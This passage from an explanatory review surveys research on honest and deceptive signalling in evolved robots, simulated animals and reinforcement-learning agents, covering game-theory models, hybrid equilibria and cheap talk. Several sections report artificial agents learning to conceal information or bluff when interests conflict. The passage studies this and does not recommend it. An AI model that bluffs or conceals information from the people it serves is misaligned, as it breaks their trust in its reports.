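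One possible reason is that each population's choice of colours was arbitrary. A searching robot from a two-signal population could have been showing the colour that its competitors had evolved to approach as a sign of food. This would have misled them, but it would not be deception in the sense used here, because the second colour had evolved for its effect on clones. The signals had finished evolving before the populations met, so the robots could not have evolved inefficient communication to gain an advantage over competitors, although *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as a case of this.

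### From robots to animals

Researchers can rerun the evolution of robots 30 times at each of five levels of relatedness, which biologists cannot do with barn swallows. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, counts this kind of control among the method's main strengths. He also considers evolved robots a weak model of evolution, but useful for generating and testing hypotheses.

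Winfield's main objection is that experimenters apply artificial selection, which he compares to animal husbandry. In the Lausanne experiments, robots were selected as parents for the points they scored in a nearly empty arena. An animal that finds food must also survive, find a mate and raise young, so getting slightly less food may not matter much to its overall reproductive success. Winfield adds that robots evolve only a short distance from what their designers built. The foraging robots started out with a light and a camera, so they can show how the use of a signal evolves but not how an animal comes to have a signalling organ.

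The robots' tiny controllers also limited what deception could evolve, because a robot's memory of the food faded within seconds. Mitri cites ravens that lead others to search empty caches, away from the real food. A robot that forgets where the food is cannot do anything comparable. The robots mostly concealed information rather than signalling falsely, but their poor memory makes this weak evidence about what competition produces in animals with better memories.

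Relatedness may also have a stronger effect in the robots than in nature. Animals that live among relatives often compete with them for food and space, and Mitri notes that, in theory, this can cancel the advantage of helping them. The experimenters ranked robots across the whole population and formed new groups in every generation, so relatives mostly competed with everyone else. The robots also could not recognise individuals or return favours. Floreano and colleagues suggest that these abilities may explain how costly communication persists among unrelated humans.

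Having 20 or 30 populations per treatment guards against flukes of mutation, but not against quirks of the arena that all the populations share, such as the number of robots that fit around the food. Floreano and Keller also co-authored every Lausanne experiment described so far, including the 2023 work on displaced communication. Independent replication would therefore be valuable. It would first have to settle some details, since the 2007 paper gives the controller ten inputs and a crossover probability of 5%, while Mitri's thesis gives eleven inputs and 20% for the same results.

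Work done elsewhere, on different systems, offers some support. Mitri describes a 2005 study by Mirolli and Parisi in which simulated foragers sent better information about edible and poisonous objects when they were more likely to be communicating with siblings. She considers it only suggestive because it lacked a statistical analysis. *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* describes a simulation closer to natural selection. It had no fitness function. Two robots reproduced whenever they came close together, and each birth killed a random robot. Communication evolved there too, but the experiment did not repeat the Lausanne one.

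### From robots to swarms

These results are more directly useful to engineers who build robot swarms, though perhaps only to a limited extent. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* calls the 2007 experiment prominent but says that only a fraction of research on evolved communication is useful for swarms.

Engineers, unlike biologists, can choose how related their subjects are. Giving every robot the same controller and scoring the swarm as a whole removes the conflict of interest that led the foraging robots to stop emitting light. Cazenille and colleagues point out that this requires a central coordinator, which is unavailable when robots must keep learning after deployment. Each robot must then estimate its own contribution, and even a slight mismatch between that estimate and the swarm's performance can reward behaviour that harms the group. In many such systems, robots also copy control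 parameters from their neighbours. Robots that meet often may therefore come to resemble relatives, and how reliably they signal could depend on which robots have been near each other.

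## When does simulated evolution favour honest signals?

The Lausanne robots signalled reliably when senders gained from the food that receivers found, because the receivers shared their genome or because robots were selected by their group's score. The biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins had predicted in 1984 that when the interests of sender and receiver conflict, senders will evolve ways to manipulate receivers, and receivers will evolve resistance. Dogs that bare their teeth might then also evolve growling, bristling hair and staring, as each round of resistance favours a louder and more demanding display. When both sides gain from the same response, receivers have no reason to resist, and signals should shrink to "conspiratorial whispers", just strong enough to detect.

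Krebs and Dawkins's argument was influential, but hardly anyone modelled it until Noble (1999) tested it with game theory and simulated evolution in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*. An earlier version of that work, *Co-operative and competitive signalling*, suggests that this was because the argument seemed to follow naturally from thinking about selfish genes, whereas biologists disagreed about whether rival theories could work and so built models of them.

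### A game about finding food

In Noble's game, the sender has found food with probability one half. The sender knows whether it has food and either calls, which lowers its payoff by Cₛ, or stays silent. The receiver knows only whether it heard a call, and either approaches, which lowers its payoff by Cᵣ, or stays where it is. If there is food and the receiver approaches, the sender gets Pₛ and the receiver gets Pᵣ, either of which can be negative. The table lists the sender's payoff first.

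| | Food | No food |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, receiver stays | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Silence, receiver approaches | Pₛ, Pᵣ − Cᵣ | 0, −Cᵣ |
| Call, receiver stays | −Cₛ, 0 | −Cₛ, 0 |
| Call, receiver approaches | Pₛ − Cₛ, Pᵣ − Cᵣ | −Cₛ, −Cᵣ |

Suppose everyone calls only when there is food and approaches only after a call. A sender with food gets Pₛ − Cₛ by calling and nothing by staying silent, so it keeps calling if Pₛ is greater than Cₛ. A receiver that hears a call keeps approaching if Pᵣ is greater than Cᵣ. Calling without food and approaching after silence both cost something and gain nothing. Honest calling is therefore stable when

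Pₛ > Cₛ > 0 and Pᵣ > Cᵣ > 0

For evolution to favour honest signals, both the sender's payoff (Pₛ) and the receiver's payoff (Pᵣ) from a successful call have to be positive. If Pₛ is negative and Pᵣ positive, the receiver gains by coming but the sender does better without it, so senders in the game stay silent. A Lausanne robot feeding among unrelated competitors was in roughly this position and responded in the same way. If Pₛ is positive and Pᵣ negative, the sender gains when the receiver comes, but the receiver does better to stay away.

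In this version of the game, a sender without food gains nothing from a visitor, so it never benefits from a false call. Conflict can therefore make senders fall silent or make receivers ignore them, but it does not favour lying.

### Where communication evolved

Noble then simulated evolution in populations of 100 to check whether communication could appear where the algebra ruled out a stable form of it. Each individual had a four-bit genome. Two bits determined whether it called with and without food, and two determined whether it approached after a call and after silence. He fixed both costs at 1 and tried every combination of whole-number payoffs from −5 to 5, running each of the 121 combinations 25 times for 500 generations. Some populations started honest. Others started without signals and first spent 100 generations in which only the receivers' behaviour could evolve.

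Honest populations generally stayed honest where both payoffs exceeded the costs, with some patchy communication where the receiver only broke even. Populations that started without signals evolved them in a much narrower region, where Pₛ was above 1 and Pᵣ was exactly 2. When Pᵣ was higher, receivers had already evolved to approach every time, so senders got visitors without calling. Always approaching gives receivers an average of Pᵣ/2 − Cᵣ, which is positive whenever Pᵣ is more than twice Cᵣ. If food were present only 10% of the time, this "blind optimism" would require Pᵣ to be more than ten times Cᵣ.

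With the fitness costs of a call and a trip both set to 1, average fitness in these populations is the same under honest calling as under blind optimism, although Noble writes that communication would have raised it. Honest calling lowers the sender's fitness by 1 whenever there is food, and blind optimism lowers the receiver's by 1, through a wasted trip, whenever there isn't. Calling is better for the population only if a call has a lower cost than a trip.

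In Noble's simulations, no population communicated when one side gained and the other lost. Noble acknowledges that whether signals can evolve despite a conflict depends on how one defines conflict. Even when both sides gain from a successful call, a sender would prefer a receiver that always came, so that it could benefit without having to call, while a receiver would prefer a sender that called honestly. If that counts as a conflict, every signal in his simulations evolved despite one.

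### Loud signals and sceptical receivers

Krebs and Dawkins expected conflict to make signals costlier, so a fair test has to let the cost vary. In a second simulation, Noble gave senders a gene for the cost of their call and receivers a threshold below which they ignored it. Signals still did not persist under conflict. In one borderline case, where Pₛ was 5 and Pᵣ was 0, communication repeatedly appeared and collapsed.

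When sender and receiver both gained, the cost of signals did vary roughly as Krebs and Dawkins had predicted. With Pₛ fixed at 5, signal cost was highest when the receiver barely broke even, and fell as the receiver gained more. Receivers with little to gain evolved high thresholds, and senders with much to gain produced signals costly enough to exceed them. Noble predicts from this that in species where males often feed chicks they didn't father, chicks should beg more loudly to the male than to the mother, because he gains less from feeding them.

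Manipulation evolved only after Noble made it harder for receivers to opt out. In one variant, receivers earned a bonus for having a low threshold, as if the same sense also helped them find food. Senders then evolved calls that drew receivers into interactions where the receivers lost, and these calls were the most costly, as Krebs and Dawkins had predicted. Receivers were still maximising their total score, but they would have seemed to act against their own interests to an observer who didn't know about the bonus. Similarly, the Lausanne robots' attraction to blue light could be exploited because it had evolved while the light was a useful cue.

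In another variant, receivers' thresholds mutated at a tenth of the usual rate. Manipulative calls also evolved there, provided senders had a lot to gain. Receivers' average thresholds were about as high as in the original simulation, so slow evolution doesn't seem to explain why they failed to escape manipulation, and Noble calls the result puzzling.

### Talking to neighbours

Oliphant (1996), in *The Dilemma of Saussurean Communication*, simulated populations that could evolve a shared code, with one symbol for each state of the world. A code evolved when selection rewarded individuals for both sending and receiving well, but not when it rewarded only receiving and senders neither gained nor lost by signalling. With only receiving rewarded, a code still evolved if the same partners met repeatedly and could respond to each other's past behaviour, or if the population was arranged in space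 so that individuals tended to communicate with relatives.

Ackley and Littman (1994), in *Altruism in the evolution of communication*, had used a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Speaking truthfully brought the speaker no tangible benefit, but most listeners were relatives. Tal (1998), in seminar notes on the paper, describes a grid of 128 by 128 groups, each with eight members that bred among themselves. All members of a group faced the same layout of food and predators. They were short-sighted but could hear well, so each could use what the others had seen. Without communication, the best possible score was −12.

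Groups also exchanged members, and how they did so mattered a lot. When a "wind" carried randomly chosen individuals to other groups, some organisms evolved communication good enough to score 26 in a group of their own kind. Other organisms, which scored only −12 among their own kind, then evolved to mislead these communicators and almost wiped them out. Ackley and Littman call these exploiters "information parasites". If the parasites' signals were false and not just disruptive, this is a clearer case of falsification than anything the Lausanne robots did.

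Communication did much better when groups exchanged members only through "festivals", a form of migration that favoured high scorers. Good communicators appeared after about 5,000 simulated days, and the best eventually scored 142. Groups of them could now usually survive a single disruptive newcomer. Tal notes that each version had only one or two runs, so the difference between wind and festivals might not replicate.

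It is also unclear how much of this was due to kinship. Noble reports Ezequiel Di Paolo's objection that neither Ackley and Littman nor Oliphant demonstrated kin selection directly, but assumed that neighbours would be relatives. When Noble put a population on a 10-by-10 grid, where individuals played and bred only with their neighbours, no communication evolved unless senders gained from it. This may be because the neighbours who would have benefited from a call were also competing to fill the same nearby squares. In Ackley and Littman's simulation, a successful group could send its offspring elsewhere.

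Spatial structure can also protect honesty by keeping cheats from reaching everyone. *Spatial Structure and the Evolution of Honest Cost-Free Signalling* describes a model in which "islands" of honest signallers survived in "seas" of dishonest ones, even though signals were cost-free. Van Baalen (2003) describes a different mechanism for alarm calls, in which false alarms make a call less credible where the temptation to cheat is high. An honest mutant with a new call, in effect a private code, can then do very well for a while.

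Reggia and colleagues, in *Conditions Enabling the Evolution*, found that food calls were most likely to evolve when food was hard to find but plentiful at each site. One would expect this if the main obstacle to calling is that the finder loses food by sharing, because a visitor to a large patch takes little that the finder could have eaten.

### Bluffing about aggression

Rivals rarely share interests. Each rival, whether or not it is prepared to fight, would like the other to retreat. De Bourcier and Wheeler (1995), in *Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving*, studied threats between simulated animals that competed for scattered food. An animal moved towards others when it was aggressive and away from those that signalled aggression. If two animals touched, they fought and both lost a lot of energy. An animal that scared others off had more food to itself.

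Each animal's genome determined how much it exaggerated its aggression, from 0% to 100%. Animals produced an offspring when their energy reached 1,000 units and starved when it ran out. There was no fitness function.

When a threat used 0.002 units of energy per unit of aggression signalled, animals that exaggerated by 75% to 100% won in every run. When it used 0.2 units, those that exaggerated by less than 50% were always dominant. At that rate, an animal with the starting aggression of 100 used 20 units on an honest threat and 40 on one twice as strong, while a particle of food supplied only 45. Raising the rate much further killed the whole population.

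De Bourcier and Wheeler conclude that high costs restrict bluffing without ending it, and that some bluffing still benefits the bluffer. Their evidence for the benefit is weaker than their evidence for the restriction, because animals could exaggerate but not understate their aggression, and each offspring had an average of 0.4 mutations in the eight bits that controlled exaggeration. Mutation would therefore have kept some bluffing going even if selection had favoured perfect honesty.

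Receivers in this experiment also could not evolve to ignore threats, because the movement rule gave every threat its full weight. This may be part of the reason extreme bluffers won. A second experiment let receivers evolve how much weight they gave to threats, and the population dynamics again depended strongly on the cost of signalling.

### What keeps an asker honest

Noble also tried a version of his game in which senders wanted a visitor whether or not they had food. Calls then stopped carrying information, and communication almost completely broke down. It recovered when he made a call five times as costly for senders without food.

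Bullock (1997), in *An exploration of signalling behaviour by both analytic and simulation means*, gives the general condition for such cases. Senders are in a high or a low state and always want a positive response, but receivers do best by responding positively only to high ones. Let Vₕ and Vₗ be what the response is worth to a high and a low sender, and Cₕ and Cₗ what the signal costs each of them. If receivers respond to the signal, only high senders use it when

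Vₕ > Cₕ and Vₗ < Cₗ

The first inequality means that signalling pays for high senders, and the second that bluffing doesn't pay for low ones.

A population may not reach an equilibrium that is algebraically possible. Bullock simulated populations on a 25-by-25 grid, starting them with random strategies, with honest senders and trusting receivers, or with no signals and no positive responses. Honesty developed only where both inequalities held, though he also found signalling equilibria that he had not identified algebraically. Signalling can evolve in a population that starts without it. While nobody signals, receivers that would respond to a signal are at no disadvantage, so they can become common by chance. The first high senders to signal then benefit.

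The best-known example of this kind of conflict is the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after the Elizabethan poet who, as he lay wounded, is said to have given his water to another soldier. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Is costly signalling among relatives too costly?*, describe it with two relatives who both need one resource. The donor has it, and the asker can signal how badly it needs it. In an additive version, which simply adds up gains and losses, let *d* be what the donor loses by giving the resource away, *r* the relatedness between the two, and *c* the cost of asking. An asker to whom the resource is worth V gains V directly but loses *r*·*d* through its relative's loss. Honest asking is stable if four conditions hold:

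1. The needier asker asks: Vₕ − *r*·*d* > *c*
2. The less needy one stays silent: Vₗ − *r*·*d* < *c*
3. The donor gives when asked: *r*·Vₕ > *d*
4. The donor keeps the resource otherwise: *r*·Vₗ < *d*

Suppose the resource is worth 0.8 to a needier asker and 0.3 to a less needy one, the donor would lose 0.2 by giving it away, and relatedness is 0.5. The donor's conditions hold, because its relatedness-weighted benefit from giving is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the asker is needier, which is more than 0.2, and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 if the asker is less needy, which is less. After subtracting the donor's loss weighted by relatedness, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, getting the resource is worth 0.7 to the needier asker and 0.2 to the less needy one. Honesty is therefore stable if an asker loses between 0.2 and 0.7 by asking. If the loss is below 0.2, both would ask, and if it is above 0.7, neither would.

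If the lesser need is worth only 0.08, the less needy asker would lose 0.02 by taking the resource, because its relative's loss matters more to it than its own small gain, so it stays silent even if asking is free. The donor and the asker now agree about who should have the resource in each case, and signals no longer need a cost to keep them honest.

Honest signalling can also be stable even when both animals would do better by abandoning it together. If needs of 0.8 and 0.3 are equally common, a donor that receives no signals does best by always giving, since the resource is worth 0.55 to its relative on average and half of that exceeds the 0.2 the donor loses. Counting effects on the relative, each interaction is then worth an average of 0.45 to the asker and 0.075 to the donor. If they signal honestly and asking costs 0.2, the least that could keep it honest, these values fall to 0.25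 and 0.05.

### Handicaps and trade-offs

Costs have been central to theories of honest signalling since 1975, when the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle. He argued that signals are reliable because they are costly, and that a peacock's train proves the bird's quality because it is a burden. Biologists were doubtful until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model that seemed to confirm the idea. He concluded that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap" (quoted in Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2023, *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals*).

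In one of Grafen's examples, a male's fitness is his mating success multiplied by his chance of survival, *q*ᵃ, where *q* is his quality and *a* is how much he advertises. One more unit of advertising cuts the chance of survival by 30% for a male with a *q* of 0.7 and by half for one with a *q* of 0.5. Low-quality males therefore advertise less, so females can judge quality from the display.

Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, argue that Grafen misread his own model. On their reading, low-quality males are honest because exaggerating would reduce their fitness through lower survival more than it would raise it through extra matings. What high-quality males give up to display does not explain this honesty. Honesty depends on differential trade-offs, meaning that senders of different quality give up different amounts of one component of fitness to gain the same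 amount of another.

The Sidney game shows that a cost borne by honest senders is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. If asking costs the less needy asker 0.25 and the needier one nothing, honesty is stable even though honest askers bear no cost. If asking costs everyone 0.1, honest askers do bear a cost, but the less needy ask as well because they still gain by asking.

Bullock had already shown that signals can be honest even if they don't cost low senders more than high ones. If a response is worth 50 to a high sender and 30 to a low one, a signal that costs both 40 is honest. If the response is worth 30 to a high sender and 50 to a low one, and the signal costs them 25 and 40 respectively, the low sender bluffs despite its higher cost.

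Számadó and colleagues also cite their own experiment, in which human players were honest in every treatment that gave different types of sender different trade-offs, whether honest signals were costly, free or profitable. Their theory predicts deception where different types of sender face the same trade-offs. For example, an edible butterfly can copy a toxic one's warning pattern if it can produce the pattern on the same terms. Deception can also put the deceiver at risk, as when a bird that feigns a broken wing draws a predator closer to itself.

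The case against handicaps in Zahavi's original sense is strong, but the claim that differential trade-offs are necessary and sufficient for honesty is less informative than it sounds. If two types of sender choose different signals, each must do better with its own, so their costs or benefits have to differ. The claim that such differences are necessary therefore nearly restates the definition of an honest equilibrium. Some differences are also not sufficient when the only choice is whether to signal, as Bullock's bluffing low sender shows. The theory is more informative when researchers can measure the trade-offs before they know whether the signals are honest.

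Számadó and colleagues also object that the Sidney game adds gains and losses, whereas survival and reproduction should be multiplied. This matters less for robots and learning agents, whose scores are usually sums of points. Even when the Lausanne robots lost points for glowing, they lost no more for a false glow than for a true one, so the penalty could discourage glowing in general but not false signals specifically.

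## Why do receivers keep responding to signals that are often false?

Biologists have described bluffing in several species, especially in aggressive encounters, as Számadó (2017) notes in *When honesty and cheating pay off*. This conflicts with a simple argument that bluffing should not last. In Smit's example of animals that threaten each other, bluffing spreads until opponents do better to ignore threats. Once receivers ignore a signal, a false one gains its sender nothing, so false signals should disappear, leaving the population with honest signals or none.

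The argument assumes that trust and bluffing must each win or lose completely. They can also hold each other at an intermediate level.

### When half of all signals are false

In an invented case, a quarter of senders are high quality and the rest are low quality. A receiver gains 1 by accepting a high-quality sender, loses 1 by accepting a low-quality one, and gets nothing by rejecting either. Every sender gains 1 if accepted. Signalling reduces a low-quality sender's payoff by 0.3 and a high-quality sender's by 0.1.

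Full honesty cannot last here, because if receivers accepted every signal, a low-quality sender would gain 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 by sending a false one. Universal bluffing cannot last either. If every low-quality sender bluffed, three quarters of signals would be false, and a receiver would lose 0.5 on average by accepting one.

Now suppose that high-quality senders always signal, low-quality senders signal a third of the time, and receivers accept 30% of signals and nobody who stays silent. In 100 encounters, 25 high-quality senders signal, and so do 25 of the 75 low-quality ones. Half of all signals are false, but nobody gains by changing:

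- A low-quality sender that signals gets 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 = 0, the same as by staying silent.
- A high-quality sender that signals gets 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.2, which is better than silence.
- A receiver that accepts a signal gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, the same as by rejecting it.
- A receiver that accepts a silent sender loses 1, because every silent sender is of low quality.

If low-quality senders start signalling half the time, there are 37.5 false signals for every 25 true ones, and a receiver loses 0.2 on average by accepting a signal. Receivers then accept fewer signals. Once they accept fewer than 30%, low-quality senders lose more than they gain by sending a false signal, so they signal less often.

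Game theorists call this a hybrid equilibrium. No individual has to randomise. For example, a third of senders could signal whatever their quality while the rest signal only when it is high, and 30% of receivers could accept every signal while the rest accept none.

Let *h* be the share of high-quality senders, *G* what a receiver gains by accepting one, and *L* what it loses by accepting a low-quality one. Let *c* be a low-quality sender's cost of signalling and *V* the value of being accepted. Then

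share of low-quality senders that signal = *hG* / ((1 − *h*)*L*)

share of signals that receivers accept = *c* / *V*

Each side's behaviour has to leave the other side indifferent between its options, so the amount of lying depends on the receivers' payoffs and the amount of trust depends on the senders' payoffs. If the penalty for a false signal doubled to 0.6, receivers would accept 60% of signals, and half of all signals would still be false. If a receiver lost 3 instead of 1 by accepting a low-quality sender, only a quarter of signals would be false.

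Receivers in this example average zero per encounter, the same as if they ignored every signal, whereas full honesty would give them 0.25. Searcy and Nowicki expected responding to be better than ignoring at equilibrium, but here it is only as good. Receivers keep responding because it does them no harm on average, and if they all stopped, low-quality senders would stop bluffing and responding would become beneficial again. By Mitri's stricter standard, the false signals would not count as deceptive, because receivers are no worse off than if they had never perceived them.

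### How often does partial honesty evolve?

Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger showed in 2013 that hybrid equilibria exist in several signalling games in which the players' interests partly conflict. An equilibrium matters little if populations rarely reach it, and Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, measured how often they do in the Sidney game.

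Kane and Zollman drew 1,000 random sets of payoffs under which full honesty would be stable, and followed each game from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of the games, very few starting populations ended up honest. They then drew 1,000 games in which signalling reduced senders' payoffs too little to keep everyone honest, and populations reached the hybrid equilibrium, where signals are partly honest, much more often. When senders could choose between a signal that reduced their payoff a lot and one that reduced it a little, partial honesty with the second signal was more likely in the vast majority of games.

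Partial honesty evolved most easily when the cost of signalling was low but not close to zero. This may be because, according to the acceptance formula, the share of signals that receivers accept approaches zero as the cost does, which makes the population hard to distinguish from one in which nobody responds.

The simulations drew payoffs at random, so they provide little evidence about which games animals actually play. They also left out mutation and chance. In *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025) included chance by simulating individual agents, and found that populations could reach hybrid equilibria and stay there over a range of signal costs. Results for aggressive signals are less consistent. According to Számadó, some earlier simulations of individuals produced a variety of mixed strategies, including bluffing, while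 others produced none.

### Learning to bluff

Agents can also learn partial honesty within their lifetimes. In *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals* (Catteeuw and Manderick, 2016), 100 learning agents played the Sidney game in random pairs, each about 10,000 times as sender and 10,000 times as receiver.

A sender was healthy or needy with equal probability. Without the resource, a needy sender died and a healthy one survived with probability 0.8. Giving the resource away cut the receiver's probability of survival from 1 to 0.8. Signalling reduced the sender's probability of survival by a fraction *c*. Each agent's payoff was its own survival plus *r* times its partner's, where *r* is their relatedness.

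The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action brings in. A sender had four estimates, for signalling and staying silent in each of its two states. A receiver also had four, for giving and keeping after a signal and after silence. After each game, an agent updated the estimate for the action it had taken:

Q ← Q + 0.1 × (payoff − Q)

An estimate of 1 fell to 0.95 after a payoff of 0.5. An agent chose the action with the highest estimate 99% of the time and a random action otherwise.

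Partial honesty emerged where full honesty is not evolutionarily stable, at signal costs up to about 0.15 and relatedness between about 0.2 and 0.3. With a cost of 0.1 and relatedness of 0.25, needy senders almost always signalled, and healthy ones bluffed about half the time. Receivers gave the resource after about 90% of signals and kept it after silence.

Catteeuw and Manderick describe this mixture as an equilibrium, but it isn't one under these payoffs. With half of the healthy senders bluffing, a third of signals are false. A receiver that gives after a signal gets 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 1.025. One that keeps the resource gets 1 if the sender was needy and 1.18 if it was bluffing, an average of 1.06. Receivers would therefore gain by giving less, and when receivers give this often, healthy senders would gain by bluffing more. In the hybrid equilibrium for these payoffs, healthy senders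 bluff only 16% of the time and receivers give after 62% of signals.

The learning rule probably accounts for the extra trust. Giving after a signal always yields 1.025, so the receiver's estimate for giving is steady. Its estimate for keeping goes up and down, and a run of needy senders can push it below 1.025. The receiver then switches to giving and tries keeping only about once in 200 signals, so the low estimate can go uncorrected for a long time.

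Another of the study's findings does fit the equilibrium analysis. At a signal cost of 0.05, bluffing was most common when relatedness was about 0.3 and became less common as relatedness fell towards 0.2, even though this increased the conflict of interest. A less closely related receiver gains less by giving to a needy sender, so fewer bluffs are enough to make the receiver stop giving.

Honest signalling also failed to emerge in most of the region where it is stable. Agents there usually learned to give without a signal, which left at least one side better off than honest signalling would have and neither side worse off. *Maynard Smith revisited*, a later reinforcement-learning study of the same game, also found that agents learned to give without a signal over a range of payoffs.

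### Receivers with thresholds

Some receivers respond to whether a signal crosses a threshold, rather than in proportion to its strength. Female variable field crickets prefer males that chirp more than three times a second, but do not distinguish between two rates on the same side of that threshold. In *Threshold assessment, categorical perception, and the evolution of reliable signaling*, Peniston, Green and colleagues (2020) modelled how such thresholds affect the honesty of signals.

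In their model, a sender's quality *q* runs from 0 to 1. A sender loses *a*(1 − *q*)*s* by sending a signal of strength *s*, so better senders lose less for the same signal. Receivers accept any signal at or above a threshold, and a sender gains 1 if every receiver accepts. If every receiver's threshold is 1, a stronger signal brings no extra gain and a weaker one is rejected. With *a* = 2, only senders with a quality above 0.5 gain more than they lose by reaching the threshold, so the signal separates better senders from worse ones. With *a* = 0.5, even the worst sender loses only 0.5 by reaching it, so every sender signals at exactly 1 and the signal carries no information about quality.

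Variation among receivers restores some of the information. If their thresholds differ, each increase in signal strength persuades a few more receivers, and better senders can increase their signals further. When thresholds vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.06, the model's formula gives signal strengths of 1.15 and 1.17 for senders of quality 0.2 and 0.6. With a standard deviation of 0.63, the strengths are 1.60 and 1.96. Greater variation also produced larger differences between good and poor senders in simulations where thresholds could evolve.

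Peniston and colleagues expect receivers to evolve to ignore an uninformative signal unless something constrains them. For example, a predator's threshold for avoiding brightly coloured prey may depend on many prey species, so it might not change when one harmless species copies the colours.

### Choosing whom to listen to

The receivers in these models meet senders at random and cannot punish a sender for a past lie. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues point out in *Honest signalling made simple* that receivers could punish a deceiver by ignoring its later signals. Paper wasps punish deceivers more harshly. Broken facial spots indicate fighting ability, and weak wasps with these spots suffer more aggression from other wasps.

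Receivers that can choose their partners could also leave a dishonest sender. In *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2022) simulated agents that learned a simple signalling game while choosing whom to associate with. Distinct signalling groups formed even when the population began uniform, and some groups combined different but complementary strategies instead of settling on a single code. This result concerns group formation and leaves open whether partner choice would reduce lying. It might, because receivers could ignore liars without giving up on the signal altogether, but deceivers could also escape their reputations by moving to new groups.

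### Telling the explanations apart

Either an equilibrium mixture or weak selection can keep receivers responding to false signals. An anglerfish's lure resembles the food of the fish it catches, and *Honest signalling made simple* explains that these fish have not evolved to avoid the lure because anglerfish are rare compared with real food. A fish that avoided everything resembling its food would be safe from anglerfish but starve. Weak selection similarly left some Lausanne robots glowing at their food.

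Receivers may also not have adapted yet. When Wischmann and colleagues put separately evolved robot populations together, neither had had a chance to adapt to the other's colours. In such cases, receivers should respond less to a false signal as evolution or learning continues, unless something such as a fixed perceptual threshold or a lack of exploration prevents them from adapting.

In simulations, an experimenter can distinguish these cases by making some receivers ignore the signal and comparing their scores with the others'. The two groups should score about the same at an equilibrium mixture. Receivers that ignore the signal should do worse where most signals are true, as with the anglerfish's prey, and better where receivers have not adapted. Adding a few receivers that can tell true signals from false ones also helps. They would gain little if false signals were rare, but in the worked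 example they would average 0.25 per encounter while all the others averaged zero.

A single measurement can mislead because populations may cycle around a hybrid equilibrium without settling on it. In Kane and Zollman's model, receivers' trust encourages bluffing, bluffing erodes trust, and the loss of trust makes bluffing unprofitable until trust recovers. At some points in this cycle, receivers would do better to ignore the signal, which would also be true if they had not adapted. A longer record would show whether their response to the signal recovers or keeps falling.

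A more distinctive test is to increase the penalty for bluffing by low-quality senders. A population at a hybrid equilibrium should eventually return to the same share of false signals, but with receivers accepting signals more often. Receivers whose response is fixed would accept the same share of signals as before, and any change would have to come from the senders.

These tests are harder to run on animals. Kane and Zollman suggest looking for variation in both how often senders bluff and how readily receivers respond, and warn that a hybrid equilibrium can look like honest signalling with some noise. But variation alone is weak evidence, since mutation produced plenty of it in the Lausanne robots. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton suggest that how behaviour changes over time could help reveal hybrid equilibria in nature.

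Experiments with people are easier to control. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes a laboratory game in which players with conflicting interests developed partly informative signals. Players in the comparison group had no conflict of interest, so the experiment could not establish whether the cost of signalling kept the signals partly honest.

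## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning send misleading messages?

In most of the signalling games described so far, honesty depended on what a signal cost its sender. Learning agents often communicate over a channel that costs nothing to use. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that messages on such a channel also don't commit the sender to anything, and that the receiver cannot verify them, so agents can lie. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. When the sender and receiver have conflicting interests, the standard theory predicts that the sender will be vague rather than lie constantly.

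### Why a biased sender is vague

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the theory in 1982. In the simplest version of their game, a sender observes a random number *x* between 0 and 1 and sends a message. The receiver then picks a number *y*. The receiver loses (*y* − *x*)², so it does best when *y* equals *x*. The sender loses (*y* − *x* − *b*)², so it does best when *y* exceeds *x* by its bias, *b*. The sender is like an adviser who earns commission and wants clients to spend slightly more than is good for them.

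If *b* is 0.05 and the receiver takes every report literally, a sender that observes 0.40 does best to report 0.45. If the receiver learns to subtract 0.05, the sender does best to add 0.10. Each further correction gives the sender a reason to exaggerate more, so exact reports cannot be an equilibrium.

Coarse messages can be. Suppose the sender indicates only which of several ranges contains *x*, and the receiver picks the midpoint of that range. If *x* lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges, the sender has to be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise senders just to one side of the boundary would switch. The sender wants a number slightly above the boundary, so the upper midpoint has to be farther away than the lower one. This works out exactly when each range is 4*b* wider than the range below it. If the lowest range has width *w*, then *N* ranges have a total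 width of *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. The total has to be 1 and *w* has to be positive, so

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the sender can sustain at most three. The three messages cover the ranges 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47 and 0.47 to 1.

None of these messages is false. The sender uses the middle one only when *x* is between 0.13 and 0.47, and the receiver responds with 0.30, which is right on average. The sender conceals the exact number but does not lead the receiver to act as if something false were true. The receiver's average loss is 0.016, compared with 0.083 without messages. The sender's bias also hurts the sender, whose average loss is 0.018 but would be only 0.0025 if it could commit to exact reports.

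The game also always has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages are unrelated to *x* and the receiver ignores them. When the bias is 0.25 or more, this is the only equilibrium.

### Two agents learning together

The theory describes which outcomes could last, but not whether learning agents would reach them. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two reinforcement-learning agents play the game with six values of *x*, spaced 0.2 apart, six messages and eleven responses. Both learned from running estimates of their payoffs, like the agents that Catteeuw and Manderick trained on the Sidney game. The two agents explored a lot at first and hardly at all by the end, with no memory of earlier rounds and no model of each other's beliefs. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias from 0 to 0.5.

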